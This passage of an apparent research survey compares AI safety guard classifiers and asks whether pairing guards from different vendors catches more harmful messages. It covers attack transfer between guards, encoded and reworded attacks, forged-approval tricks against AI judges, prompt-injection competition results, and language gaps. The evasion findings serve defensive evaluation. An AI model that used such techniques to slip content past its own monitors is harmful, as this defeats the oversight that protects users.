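Shared training material is harder to detect. Li and colleagues trained their policy-following guard partly on BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0, which other developers also use to train fixed-category guards. They generated its reasoning examples with Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba also used as a teacher when correcting the labels for its fixed-category guard, Qwen3Guard.

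Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the correct verdict and asked only for the reasoning, so the model's mistaken verdicts couldn't enter the training data directly. *ConsisGuard* (2026) describes a similar method but adds a check that discards reasoning that doesn't support the verdict. A guard trained on this reasoning can still inherit the teacher's habits of explanation, such as which details it treats as signs of bad intent. Kazemi Rad and colleagues used gpt-oss-120B to score the quality of their guard's reasoning during training, which could similarly make the guard's reasoning more like that of OpenAI's models.

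None of these studies measured how much each shared source contributes to joint misses. Karne's counts are the most direct evidence that the two kinds of guard fail differently, but they cover only one policy-following guard, and its unstable verdicts lower its correlation with any other guard. A clearer test would run one base model as both a fixed-category guard and a policy-following guard, then repeat this with a second base model. If the two versions of the same model missed different requests, a deployer could get much of the benefit of a second guard without a second vendor.

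## Tests of whether an attack on one guard works on another

Most of the tests described so far used requests that had not been altered to get past a particular guard. An attacker with a private copy of an open guard can try altered versions of a harmful message until one passes. The attack transfers if that message also gets past a different guard. *AnchorRep* (2026), which studies transfer between main models, strictly defines the setting as one where the attacker has full access to one model and never queries the other while preparing the attack.

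Against this attacker, the transfer rate is the stack's joint miss rate. Suppose the attacker prepares 100 messages that all pass guard A. If guard B flags 90 of them, 10 get through, and both rates are 10%. If B flags none, it adds no protection against this attack, however well it does on ordinary traffic. The failure correlation φ can't be calculated here, because A misses every message and so its results don't vary. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives the general rule that another model can outperform the attacked one on the altered inputs only if the two disagree often enough about those inputs.

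A transfer rate also needs a baseline. If B would have missed 8 of the 100 messages before the attacker altered them, a transfer rate of 10% means the alterations hardly affected B.

### Inputs prepared against one classifier

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured transfer directly, using 49 inputs that a small safety classifier passed after an automated attack had altered them. Comparing that classifier's scores with Llama Guard's caught 37 of the 49, so 12 (24%) got past both. Another classifier, Text-Moderation, caught 46. OpenAI's general model GPT-4o-mini flagged 41 and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts.

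A second model therefore caught most of the attacks, but the number caught depended on which model was used. Leong found no clear evidence that differences in architecture explained the results, although a comparison of four classifiers could easily miss such an effect. A deployer would need to test how often attacks transfer between the two models it plans to use.

*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports that prompts prepared against an open chat model got past four guards from Meta and OpenAI about 82% of the time on average, so attackers may not need a copy of a guard. Without the guards' miss rates on the original requests, it is unclear how much altering the requests helped.

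### Ten guards and unfamiliar prompts

An attacker doesn't need to tailor a request to a particular guard if the same style of request gets past most guards. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guards on 1,445 English prompts. 1,300 came from public collections that guard developers may have trained on. The other 145 were new, and most presented a harmful request as ordinary professional work.

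Young compared the accuracy of ten guards on the two sets and published the results for nine. Accuracy also counts harmless prompts, which made up about 500 of the 1,300 familiar prompts but only 10 of the new ones. A guard that passes nearly everything will therefore seem to do much worse on the new set. To correct for this, the last two columns give the share of harmful prompts that each guard flagged, calculated from the published totals. The figures for new prompts are ranges because the totals don't show how the guards judged the 10 harmless ones.

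| Guard | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, new | Gap in points | Recall, familiar | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% | 47–55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 33% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 82% | 43–50% |
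| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 48% | 22–30% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84% | 37–44% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90% | 29–36% |

The 26-point gap for Llama Guard 3 8B comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts, because its recall was about as low on familiar prompts as on new ones. The drops at the bottom of the table are real, since Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3, from three different vendors, did best on familiar prompts and then lost between about two-fifths and two-thirds of their recall on new ones. The two guards with the smallest gaps did well on new prompts partly because they flag readily, and each wrongly flagged about a third of all the harmless prompts in the test.

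Either training on the public prompts or a harder style of request could explain the drops, and Young could not separate the two. Some of the new prompts also ask a shop to make exceptions to its own rules, which most harm taxonomies don't cover, so a guard could reasonably allow them.

At least seven of the ten guards misjudged each of 291 prompts. If the guards had erred independently at their overall rates, about 140 such prompts would be expected. The hardest class was 28 requests framed as corporate business. Llama Guard 3 1B flagged seven of them, and the published error rate implies that the other nine guards gave only about two correct verdicts between them. All ten guards together would therefore have caught at most about nine of the 28.

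Two guards also sometimes answered a message instead of judging it, which left the application without a verdict. NVIDIA's did so in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%.

### Altered images and encoded text

Some attacks exploit details of one model and hardly transfer to others. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that barely visible changes to harmless images caused false alarms 76% to 86% of the time on the targeted guard, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on guards with different image-processing components.

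Low transfer doesn't protect a stack from this attack, because under the either-flags rule each added guard gives the attacker another target. If attacks that cause misses transferred this rarely, a second guard would be very valuable.

Encoded text shows nearly the opposite pattern. The attacker encodes a request in a way that a capable main model can often decode, and a guard that can't decode it has little to classify. *TRACE* tested 18 guards on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, some encoded. The table gives F1 scores for ten of the guards.

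| Guard | All prompts | Encoded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 43.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B (Alibaba) | 88.3 | 48.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 87.0 | 15.2 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard | 86.0 | 28.6 |
| Octopus (Alibaba) | 82.6 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5 | 47.3 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 39.9 | 0 |

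An F1 of zero means the guard caught none of the prompts labelled harmful. WildGuard, Octopus and the first Llama Guard come from three vendors and are built on base models from three companies, yet a stack of all three would have missed every encoded prompt labelled harmful.

Even the better scores are probably poor. The two sizes of ShieldGemma had identical scores on encoded prompts in both languages, which suggests that they flagged everything. If so, a guard can get an F1 of 47 by flagging every prompt, and Llama Guard 3's 55 is only slightly better. Only about 31% of the encoded prompts would then have been labeled "harmful", although they came from a collection of harmful requests. Three AI models assigned most of the labels, and they may also have failed to decode the prompts.

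No guard scored above 43 on the main model's replies to encoded prompts, so checking replies didn't solve the problem. A deployer could instead decode text in common codes before passing it to any guard, which would probably help more than adding another guard that can't read those codes.

### The same attacks on different kinds of judge

Attacks can also change how a message is presented while leaving it readable. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent the same altered messages to the decision model Jev, five general models acting as judges (two GPT models from OpenAI and three GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai), and Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. An attack counted as successful only if a system passed a message it had flagged before the alteration.

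When the systems screened requests to a chatbot, the most effective attack made a harmful request look milder. It reversed 56% and 54% of the two GPT models' blocks, 15% to 28% of the GLM models' and 9% of Jev's. Some of these reversals may have been correct, because the altered request was for less than the original. Jev resisted the attack partly because it was stricter, flagging 27% of harmless requests compared with 9% to 17% for the general models.

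Encoding was much less effective against Jev than against many guards in *TRACE*, reversing at most 10% of Jev's blocks. Translating requests into Chinese reversed 8% to 14% of blocks for Jev and the five general models, with no clear difference between them.

The ranking changed when the task was to detect phishing emails. Forged evidence that other systems had approved an email made Jev let through 29% of the emails it had previously flagged, compared with 28% and 33% for the GPT models and 8% to 11% for the GLM models. A misleading statement about an email's purpose had no effect on Jev but made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing it had previously caught. On a separate test for hidden instructions, the same statement raised the share Prompt Guard 2 flagged from 66% to 100%.

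An alteration that gets a message past one guard can therefore make another guard flag it, in which case the attack would fail under the either-flags rule. Vendor also seems to matter more here than in Yang's experiment, because the two GPT models had similar weaknesses and the GLM models did better against both attacks. But five models from two companies are a small sample, and the success rates don't show whether two judges passed the same messages.

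An attacker could put several alterations into one message. When Li, Huang and colleagues combined two kinds of forgery, 29% of attacks on Jev succeeded, compared with 24% for the more successful kind alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They didn't test combinations aimed at two different judges.

### Attacks that beat strong models

The largest set of transfer results comes from a public competition on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The competition tested main models, not guards. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues collected 8,648 successful attacks from 464 participants, then reran 2,679 of them on every model in the competition (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026).

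Transfer depended heavily on which model an attack first succeeded on. The 44 attacks that had succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had succeeded on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 but worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. Attacks also sometimes failed when the researchers repeated them on the original model. On the most robust model families, repeated attacks worked at least half the time, so a transfer rate of 44% to 81% may be close to the rate on the original target.

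Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Selection could also explain the pattern, because an attack that beats a strong model is likely to be strong. Participants could also adapt a successful attack for other models, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

If guards behave the same way, an attacker who beats the stronger guard in a stack will often get past the weaker one with no extra work. Results in *CourtGuard* (2026) fit this for one pair of guards. In one class of attack, where every prompt was harmful, WildGuard caught 98% of the prompts and ShieldGemma 9B caught none. The two together would have caught the same 98% as WildGuard alone.

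The ranking of guards varies by attack, however. In *TRACE*, PolyGuard 8B had the highest overall score but nearly the lowest on encoded prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B did best on those prompts despite a mediocre overall score, so a stack can still benefit from a guard that is weaker overall.

### An attacker who prepares for the whole stack

High transfer is strong evidence against pairing two guards, because it means an attacker can beat both after studying only one. Low transfer supports the pairing less strongly, since it shows only that the second guard stops an attacker who can't test against it.

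The transfer rate is roughly a lower limit on how often a well-informed attacker can succeed. If an attacker gets 80% of requests past guard A and 6% of those also pass guard B, about 5% get through the stack. Someone with access to both guards could do at least as well by designing the attack against A alone, and would probably do better by searching for messages that pass both.

Leong tested such an attacker with full access to two versions of the same classifier, saved at different stages of training. Both versions scored the input as safe for 11 of 20 prompts (55%). This result isn't directly comparable with the 24% that got past both the small classifier and Llama Guard, because the two versions were much more alike. In a related test, the attack stalled on 70% of prompts with one pair and on 30% with another.

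Even a test against the full stack shows only how well it handles the attacks included in the test. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their one guard model let through 3% of attacks of one kind and 19% of another. An attacker's access also matters, because it is harder to practice attacks on a guard that the deployer has trained on its own data than on an open one.

Low transfer also gives less protection against an attacker who makes repeated attempts. Suppose 6% of the messages prepared against guard A also pass guard B, and an attacker sends 20 different ones. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one gets through. But guard B would flag about 19 of the 20. A deployer that suspends accounts after several flags could stop most such attackers before they succeed, while one that only blocks each flagged message would probably let the attacker succeed eventually.

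## Tests in low-resource languages and code-mixed text

A guard can miss harmful messages because of the language they are in, even when nobody is trying to evade it. To look for weaknesses that vendors share, testers can translate one set of harmful requests into several languages and run several vendors' guards on every version. If a guard catches the requests in English but misses them in Tamil, the cause must be the language or a poor translation. If every vendor's guard fails in Tamil, a second vendor adds little there, but if only some fail, one vendor's guard can catch what another's misses.

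A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training AI models, even if it has many speakers. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) lists 2,400 megabytes of Swahili in one large web collection but only 5 megabytes of Wolof, which about five million people speak. A guard's training data may therefore contain very few sentences like "Nanga def?" (Wolof for "How are you?").

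Code-mixed text switches between languages within a message or sentence. For example, "Kal meeting hai, please be on time" starts in Hindi ("There's a meeting tomorrow") and ends in English. The Hindi part is also transliterated from its usual script, Devanagari, into the Latin alphabet.

Differences in language can make two guards' misses correlated, just as differences in wording can. Suppose half of a service's harmful messages are in English, where each of two guards misses 20%, and half are in Tamil, where each misses 98%. Each guard then misses 59% overall, and multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 35% of the messages get past both. If the misses are independent within each language, the true figure is 50%, and φ is 0.63. A deployer with multilingual traffic should therefore measure joint misses separately for each language.

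### The same messages in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil

In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called RabakBench from 1,341 messages in Singlish, an English-based creole that borrows from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. They translated each message into Chinese, Malay and Tamil and ran 13 guards on all four versions. The table gives F1 scores for eight of the guards.

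| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 42.3 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 43.5 |
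| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |

WildGuard, Bedrock and Perspective flagged almost nothing in Tamil. Their F1 scores imply that they caught about 1.2%, 0.3% and 0.5% of the harmful Tamil messages, respectively, unless their flags were worse than chance. The guards come from three different vendors, but even if no two of them caught the same message, all three missed about 98% of the harmful messages. Bedrock's result may be out of date because the researchers used default settings and may have tested Amazon's older Classic tier instead of the Standard tier, which supports more languages.

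Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard still worked in Tamil, so the failure was not common to all vendors. Adding either one to WildGuard would catch more harmful Tamil messages.

The higher scores need more caution. About 77% of the messages are unsafe, so a guard that flagged every message would get an F1 of about 87, and no guard in the table beats that. Llama Guard 4 scores higher in Tamil than in Singlish, but that doesn't necessarily mean it understands Tamil better. A guard that flagged messages at random would get almost exactly the same two scores, 61 if it flagged half of them and 74 if it flagged 71%.

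The test also put some guards at a disadvantage. Chua and colleagues generated 293 of the messages by searching for ones that at least one of five guards would misclassify, and those five included Bedrock, Azure, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Llama Guard 3.

Guards can share false alarms as well as misses. Singlish speakers use "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro) to express frustration, but most of the guards flagged it as self-harm.

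### Ukrainian and Thai

*PolyGuard* reports recall for several guards on toxic text in Ukrainian and Thai. These figures are enough to calculate minimum joint miss rates without assuming anything about false alarms.

| Guard | Ukrainian | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Google's text moderation service | 86.6% | 41.8% |
| PolyGuard (Qwen version) | 65.2% | 46.5% |
| Aegis-Guard, stricter version | 62.8% | 67.3% |
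| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 41.6% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| MD-Judge | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| DuoGuard | 0.7% | 9.3% |

At least 78% of the Ukrainian text and at least 74% of the Thai text got past all of the last four guards, even though Thai is one of the eight languages that Meta lists for Llama Guard 3. This is probably partly because Meta's taxonomy leaves out profanity and many insults. Even in one of the English sets, Llama Guard 3 caught only 40% of the toxic text.

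The gap between the two recalls implies that Google's service caught at least 77% of the toxic Ukrainian text that Llama Guard 3 missed. But the test included only toxic text, so it didn't measure how much harmless Ukrainian text Google's service would have blocked.

### Southeast Asian languages and local taboos

In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of language and culture. They wrote or collected 21,640 prompts and replies in English and seven regional languages: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. One part contains general requests from English benchmarks, and another contains requests for content that encourages people to break a local taboo. Native speakers checked the translations and labels.

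The table reports AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a guard's performance across all thresholds. A guard that scored prompts at random would have an AUPRC roughly equal to the percentage of prompts that are harmful.

| Guard | General, English | General, regional languages | Taboos, English | Taboos, regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 90.6 | 55.0 | 45.9 |
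| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 56.7 | 47.4 |
| PolyGuard (Ministral version) | 93.0 | 88.3 | 53.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 92.6 | 84.6 | 46.0 | 32.4 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 88.0 | 78.3 | 45.5 | 40.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.0 | 83.2 | 52.2 | 55.7 |
| LionGuard 2 | 85.6 | 72.7 | 46.7 | 41.9 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 74.5 | 37.6 | 30.2 |

Every guard in the table did worse on the general requests in the regional languages than in English. The average drop across all the models tested was 5.7 points, and Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages. These drops were much smaller than the severe drops in RabakBench.

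Scores fell much further on the taboo requests, by about 36 points on average, and just as far in English. A deployer can't fix this by translating the requests, because the guards apparently lack knowledge of the local norms. But part of the drop comes from the scoring. When annotators couldn't agree whether a request was harmful, the researchers labelled it "sensitive" and counted it as safe. The taboo requests include more of these cases, so a smaller share count as harmful, which lowers AUPRC even for an equally good guard.

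ShieldGemma 9B did better than the other guards on taboos in the regional languages but averaged an F1 of only 32 on RabakBench. The threshold may explain the difference. RabakBench used the standard threshold of 0.5, whereas Tasawong and colleagues found that ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B had their best F1 scores at about 0.1. A deployer who seems to need a second vendor for Malay or Thai may therefore only need to lower the threshold for those languages, if they can tolerate the extra false alarms.

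### African languages and Arabic

Azime and colleagues tested five families of guards on about 1,000 prompts in each of ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Nearly half of the guards had an average F1 of 53% or less. About half the prompts are harmful and the F1 is averaged over safe and unsafe prompts, so random guessing would score about 50%.

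Llama Guard and WildGuard erred mostly by missing harmful prompts, while ShieldGemma, PolyGuard and DynaGuard erred mostly by flagging harmless ones. Pairing one guard from each group would reduce misses, but largely because the second guard flags so many prompts, including harmless ones.

Guards also disagree about Arabic text. *SalamahBench* (2026) used Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard to judge the replies of three Arabic chat models to 8,270 prompts, each in standard Arabic and five dialects. Llama Guard 4 flagged 1,349 replies from one model, Fanar 2, and 4,388 from another, Karnak 1. Qwen3Guard also rated Karnak 1 as less safe than Fanar 2, but PolyGuard rated Fanar 2 as less safe. The guards must therefore disagree about many individual replies, so one could catch what another misses, but the totals don't show which guard was right.

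Gaps can also appear within one language. Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) collected 24,051 prompts in standard Arabic and five dialects for *ArabicDialectSafety*, and found much weaker results for the Algerian and Moroccan dialects than for varieties with more training text. A vendor's claim to support Arabic is therefore weak evidence that its guard will handle Moroccan Arabic well.

### Code-mixed text

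*PolyGuard* also tested guards on code-mixed versions of harmful English requests, and on translated and code-mixed versions of NVIDIA's Aegis test. The table gives F1 scores.

| Guard | Harmful requests, English | Harmful requests, code-mixed | Aegis, English | Aegis, translated | Aegis, code-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (Qwen version) | 94.1 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| MD-Judge | 91.2 | 50.0 | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 |
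| Aegis-Guard | 90.9 | 81.4 | 83.9 | 75.2 | 80.4 |
| Google's text moderation service | 83.1 | 82.2 | 74.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 82.8 | 74.2 | 73.3 | 63.8 | 68.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.7 | 79.8 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
| Perspective API | 53.8 | 32.5 | 31.2 | 26.1 | 27.3 |

The ranking of guards also changes between English and code-mixed requests. MD-Judge was among the best guards on English requests and among the worst on the code-mixed versions, while Llama Guard 3 scored the same on both. A deployer choosing two guards by their English scores would probably pick MD-Judge over Llama Guard 3, which would be a mistake for code-mixed traffic.

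On the Aegis test, most guards performed better on code-mixed text than on fully translated text, presumably because the code-mixed text kept some of the English words they relied on. Code-mixed text may therefore be no harder to classify than a translation if the harmful words stay in English, but it may be harder if they are in another language.

Transliteration adds another difficulty. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tested general language models on Indian languages written in Latin letters and mixed with English, and most scored below 50% at detecting harmful text. These were not guard products, but vendors build guards from similar models. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) suggests that models struggle with mixed Hindi and English because it has no standard spelling and they have seen little of it in training.

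### Why guards from different vendors have the same gaps

The most basic shared cause is a shortage of training text, since the web has little Wolof for any vendor to use. Azime and colleagues also measured how well general models write in the ten African languages. Llama 3.1 8B, the base model of Llama Guard 3, scored 8 out of 100 for language quality, compared with 74 in English. OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B scored 6, compared with 54 in English. A guard built on either model starts with a poor grasp of these languages, although reading a language is easier than writing it.

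A guard's misses matter most where the main model is better at the language than the guard. Many weak models in the study gave no harmful help only because their replies were incoherent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 86 for language quality in the same languages, so it could fluently answer a harmful request that a guard weaker in the language had missed.

How a model splits text into tokens may also contribute. A common English word is often a single token, while a word in Tamil or Amharic script may be split into many fragments that carry little meaning on their own. Transliterated words with several spellings have a similar problem. For example, "nahi" and "nahin" both spell the Hindi word for "not" but may be split differently. None of these tests isolated the effect of tokenization, so its size is uncertain.

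Many multilingual guards are trained on machine-translated English data. PolyGuard's training set has 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, and 1.47 million of them are translations from WildGuardMix, whose labels came largely from GPT-4. The researchers copied each English label to all the translations, so one mistaken label could become 17 mistaken examples. A deployer who adds PolyGuard to WildGuard covers more languages but may keep many of the same labelling errors. *PL-Guard* (2025), which describes a Polish guard benchmark, also notes PolyGuard's heavy reliance on translation and on automatic conversion between taxonomies.

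The translations seem to be less of a problem. People labelled 50 examples per language, and their majority verdicts on the English originals closely matched those on the translations (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Removing poor translations from the training data helped one version of PolyGuard but not the other.

The more serious weakness is that translated English data contains little of what people in other countries find harmful. For example, ShieldGemma allowed a prompt that assumed all Indonesians are Muslim. Azime and colleagues consulted experts on AI policy in Africa and added categories for manipulation and for threats to infrastructure or society, which English benchmarks often leave out. Models missed these categories most often. Two guards with taxonomies written for American users could both allow such content, even if they read the language well.

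### Guards trained for one region

In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) trained a regional guard on synthetic examples about Southeast Asian customs, food, festivals and politics, with about 870,000 examples per language. Its largest version averaged an AUPRC of 80.0 for prompts on the local parts of SEA-SafeguardBench, compared with 78.0 for ShieldGemma 27B, 75.4 for the best version of Qwen3Guard and 66.9 for OpenAI's endpoint. On taboo requests in the regional languages, it scored 61.7, compared with 59.4 for ShieldGemma 27B and 49.0 for Qwen3Guard.

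SEA-Guard's gain over the best global guard is about 2 points, and the same research group made both the guard and the benchmark. SEA-Guard had a larger lead over ShieldGemma 27B on replies, scoring 74.3 to 60.5, but Qwen3Guard was close behind at 72.8.

A guard built for one country may not work in neighbouring countries. LionGuard 2, which Singapore's government technology agency developed for local use, did worse than most global open guards on the wider region's languages. Its average score for prompts on the same local tests was 65.7.

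*FanarGuard* (2025) describes an Arabic guard with 2 billion parameters that performed about as well in Arabic as in English. On Arabic translations of standard benchmarks, it and PolyGuard outperformed guards designed mainly for English, though Llama Guard 3 scored only slightly lower, with an average F1 of 0.76. PolyGuard, a global multilingual guard, therefore matched the regional guard on general harms, and the regional guard's main advantage would be on cultural harms.

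The results for Indian languages are harder to trust. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 about 0.056 higher than that of CultureGuard, an earlier multilingual guard, across ten Indian languages. But its training and test data both come from an NVIDIA safety dataset run through Google Translate, so familiarity with that dataset and with Google's phrasing raises the score. The examples about Indian culture were originally in Hindi, and the Tamil and Bengali versions are translations.

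Bramhecha and colleagues also report that IndicGuard flagged no safe prompts on XSTest, but their percentages are consistent only if exactly one of the 450 prompts counted as safe. The standard version has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. IndicGuard flagged 263 prompts in all, so if the researchers used the standard version, at least 63 of the flagged prompts were safe.

Small classifiers can do well when they have good local data. Zaghouani and colleagues fine-tuned MARBERTv2, an Arabic language model, to separate safe from unsafe prompts. It reached an F1 of 0.95, well ahead of leading general models working from instructions alone, though it had the advantage of training on the same dataset. In the African tests, the best open model was a general one adapted to African languages. It scored 90.6%, far above any guard, so a deployer might do better to give such a model a safety policy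 than to buy another guard.

### Translating before screening

A deployer can also translate each message into English before passing it to an existing guard. RabakBench indicates how much this could help at best. WildGuard scored 2.3 on the Tamil messages and 78.9 on the Singlish originals, so a perfect translation back would recover nearly all of the loss without a second vendor.

*Going PLACES* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compared code-mixed prompts for image generators with versions in which Google Translate had turned the non-English parts into English. Of the prompts that ShieldGemma flagged in English, about 39% had passed when code-mixed. For Perspective API, the share was about 25%. Some other prompts were flagged when code-mixed but passed in English, so a deployer who screened only the translation would lose those detections. The comparison doesn't show which verdicts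 were correct.

Translation software can remove the wording a guard needs to recognize a harmful message. Chua and colleagues found that standard translation models often soften toxic text or mistranslate slang, and they had to give their translation model up to 20 examples with each message to prevent this. If every guard in a stack reads the same translation, one softened insult can get past all of them. Screening both the original and the translation would avoid this, but it would cause more false alarms and add another check per message.

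### Policies written for a language or country

A deployer using a policy-following guard can describe local norms in the policy, but this helps only if the guard's training already covered the country to some extent. Tasawong and colleagues instructed three general models to consider the norms of the relevant country when judging taboo requests. A Gemma model with extra training on Southeast Asian text improved by 7.3 points in the regional languages, but Llama 3.3 70B got worse by 2.7 points and GPT-4o by 1.5.

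The language of the policy matters too. In *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, Pakzad (2026) at Mozilla.ai describes work based on 120 pairs of refugee and asylum scenarios in English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. Native speakers scored chatbots' answers, and the team turned recurring failures, such as unsafe referrals, into guard policies in English and Farsi. Guards gave different scores under the two language versions of the same policy.

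The guards also approved answers they had no way to check, such as a referral to an organisation that might not exist. Pakzad's team therefore built a version that could search the web, and 35 people compared it with one that couldn't. The two gave the same verdict 90% of the time. A second language model would have had the same difficulty checking whether an organisation exists, so adding search may help more with this kind of error than adding another model.

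### A regional guard or a second global vendor

The better choice depends on what the first guard misses. If it barely works in the language, as with WildGuard in Tamil, a global guard with wide language coverage is the better-supported addition. Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba says supports 119 languages and dialects, was the most consistent guard in RabakBench and did well on general requests in Southeast Asian languages. A global guard with the same gap as the first, such as Perspective API, would add almost nothing.

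If the first guard already handles the language well, a regional guard probably adds more than another global one, because the remaining misses are more likely to involve local taboos. The evidence for this is weak and comes mainly from SEA-Guard, whose lead over the best global guard was small. None of these studies counted how often a regional and a global guard both miss the same harmful text at equal false positive rates. Regional guards also share origins with global ones. SEA-Guard's largest version and IndicGuard are both built on Gemma 3, so either may share some weaknesses with Google's ShieldGemma.

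## Audits of commercial services whose workings are hidden

A deployer can learn from published documents that SEA-Guard and ShieldGemma are both built on Gemma models. Vendors of hosted safety services usually publish much less. Someone who buys two of these services may not know what base model either one uses, who or what labelled its training data, or whether its vendor passes messages to a subcontractor.

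The deployer can still send both services the same harmful messages and count how many get past both. That count matters most for protection, but the services' origins matter too, because two services with the same base model might do well together on today's test and then both miss a new kind of message.

### Five text services and hate speech

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five services from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in 2024. Two of the five, Perspective API and Google's text moderation service, share a parent company. The table shows results on two of the four datasets. ToxiGen consists mostly of machine-written statements that express hate without slurs, and Civil Comments contains longer comments written by people.

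| Service | ToxiGen: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hate missed | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 52% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| Google text moderation | 36% | 39% | 2% | 58% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 54% | 6% | 26% | 17% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 64% | 16% | 28% | 20% |
| Perspective API | 75% | 1% | 21% | 3% |

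The audit lists OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as 33%, but the accuracy and F1 scores it reports both imply a rate of about 54%, so the table uses the higher figure.

Every service missed much more of the hate in ToxiGen. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services rely heavily on words that name a group. For example, "Being Muslim is fun" got an average toxicity score of 0.42, while "Being Christian is fun" got 0.36. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Hateful statements that avoided slurs and group names often passed, especially if they contained positive words such as "lucky" or "brave". Most services also often missed hate against disabled people.

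The audit doesn't report how many statements any two services both missed. Their separate miss rates imply that at least 39% of ToxiGen's hateful statements got past both Microsoft's service and Perspective. That minimum doesn't show that the two share errors, because the overlap would be 48% if their misses were unrelated. The clearest evidence of shared errors comes from false alarms. The audit gives examples of harmless descriptive sentences about minority groups that every service except Perspective flagged.

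The default threshold caused some of the misses. A randomly chosen hateful statement from ToxiGen had an 83% chance of scoring higher on Perspective than a randomly chosen harmless one, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements. For Microsoft's service, the chance was only 67%.

Labelling errors can make services look more alike than they are, as they can in the benchmarks of open guards. Two of the researchers reread 1,086 of the misses and judged that 7% to 12% were not hateful, depending on the service.

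### Real incidents and altered images

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 68 conversations in which a deployed chatbot had publicly embarrassed or harmed the company behind it. They also rewrote each conversation so that the chatbot behaved properly. The table shows how many of the original and rewritten conversations each of five commercial services flagged.

| Service | Harmful conversations flagged (of 68) | Corrected conversations flagged (of 68) |
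|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 8 | 0 |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 19 |
| Azure AI Content Safety, with its attack detector | 33 | 1 |
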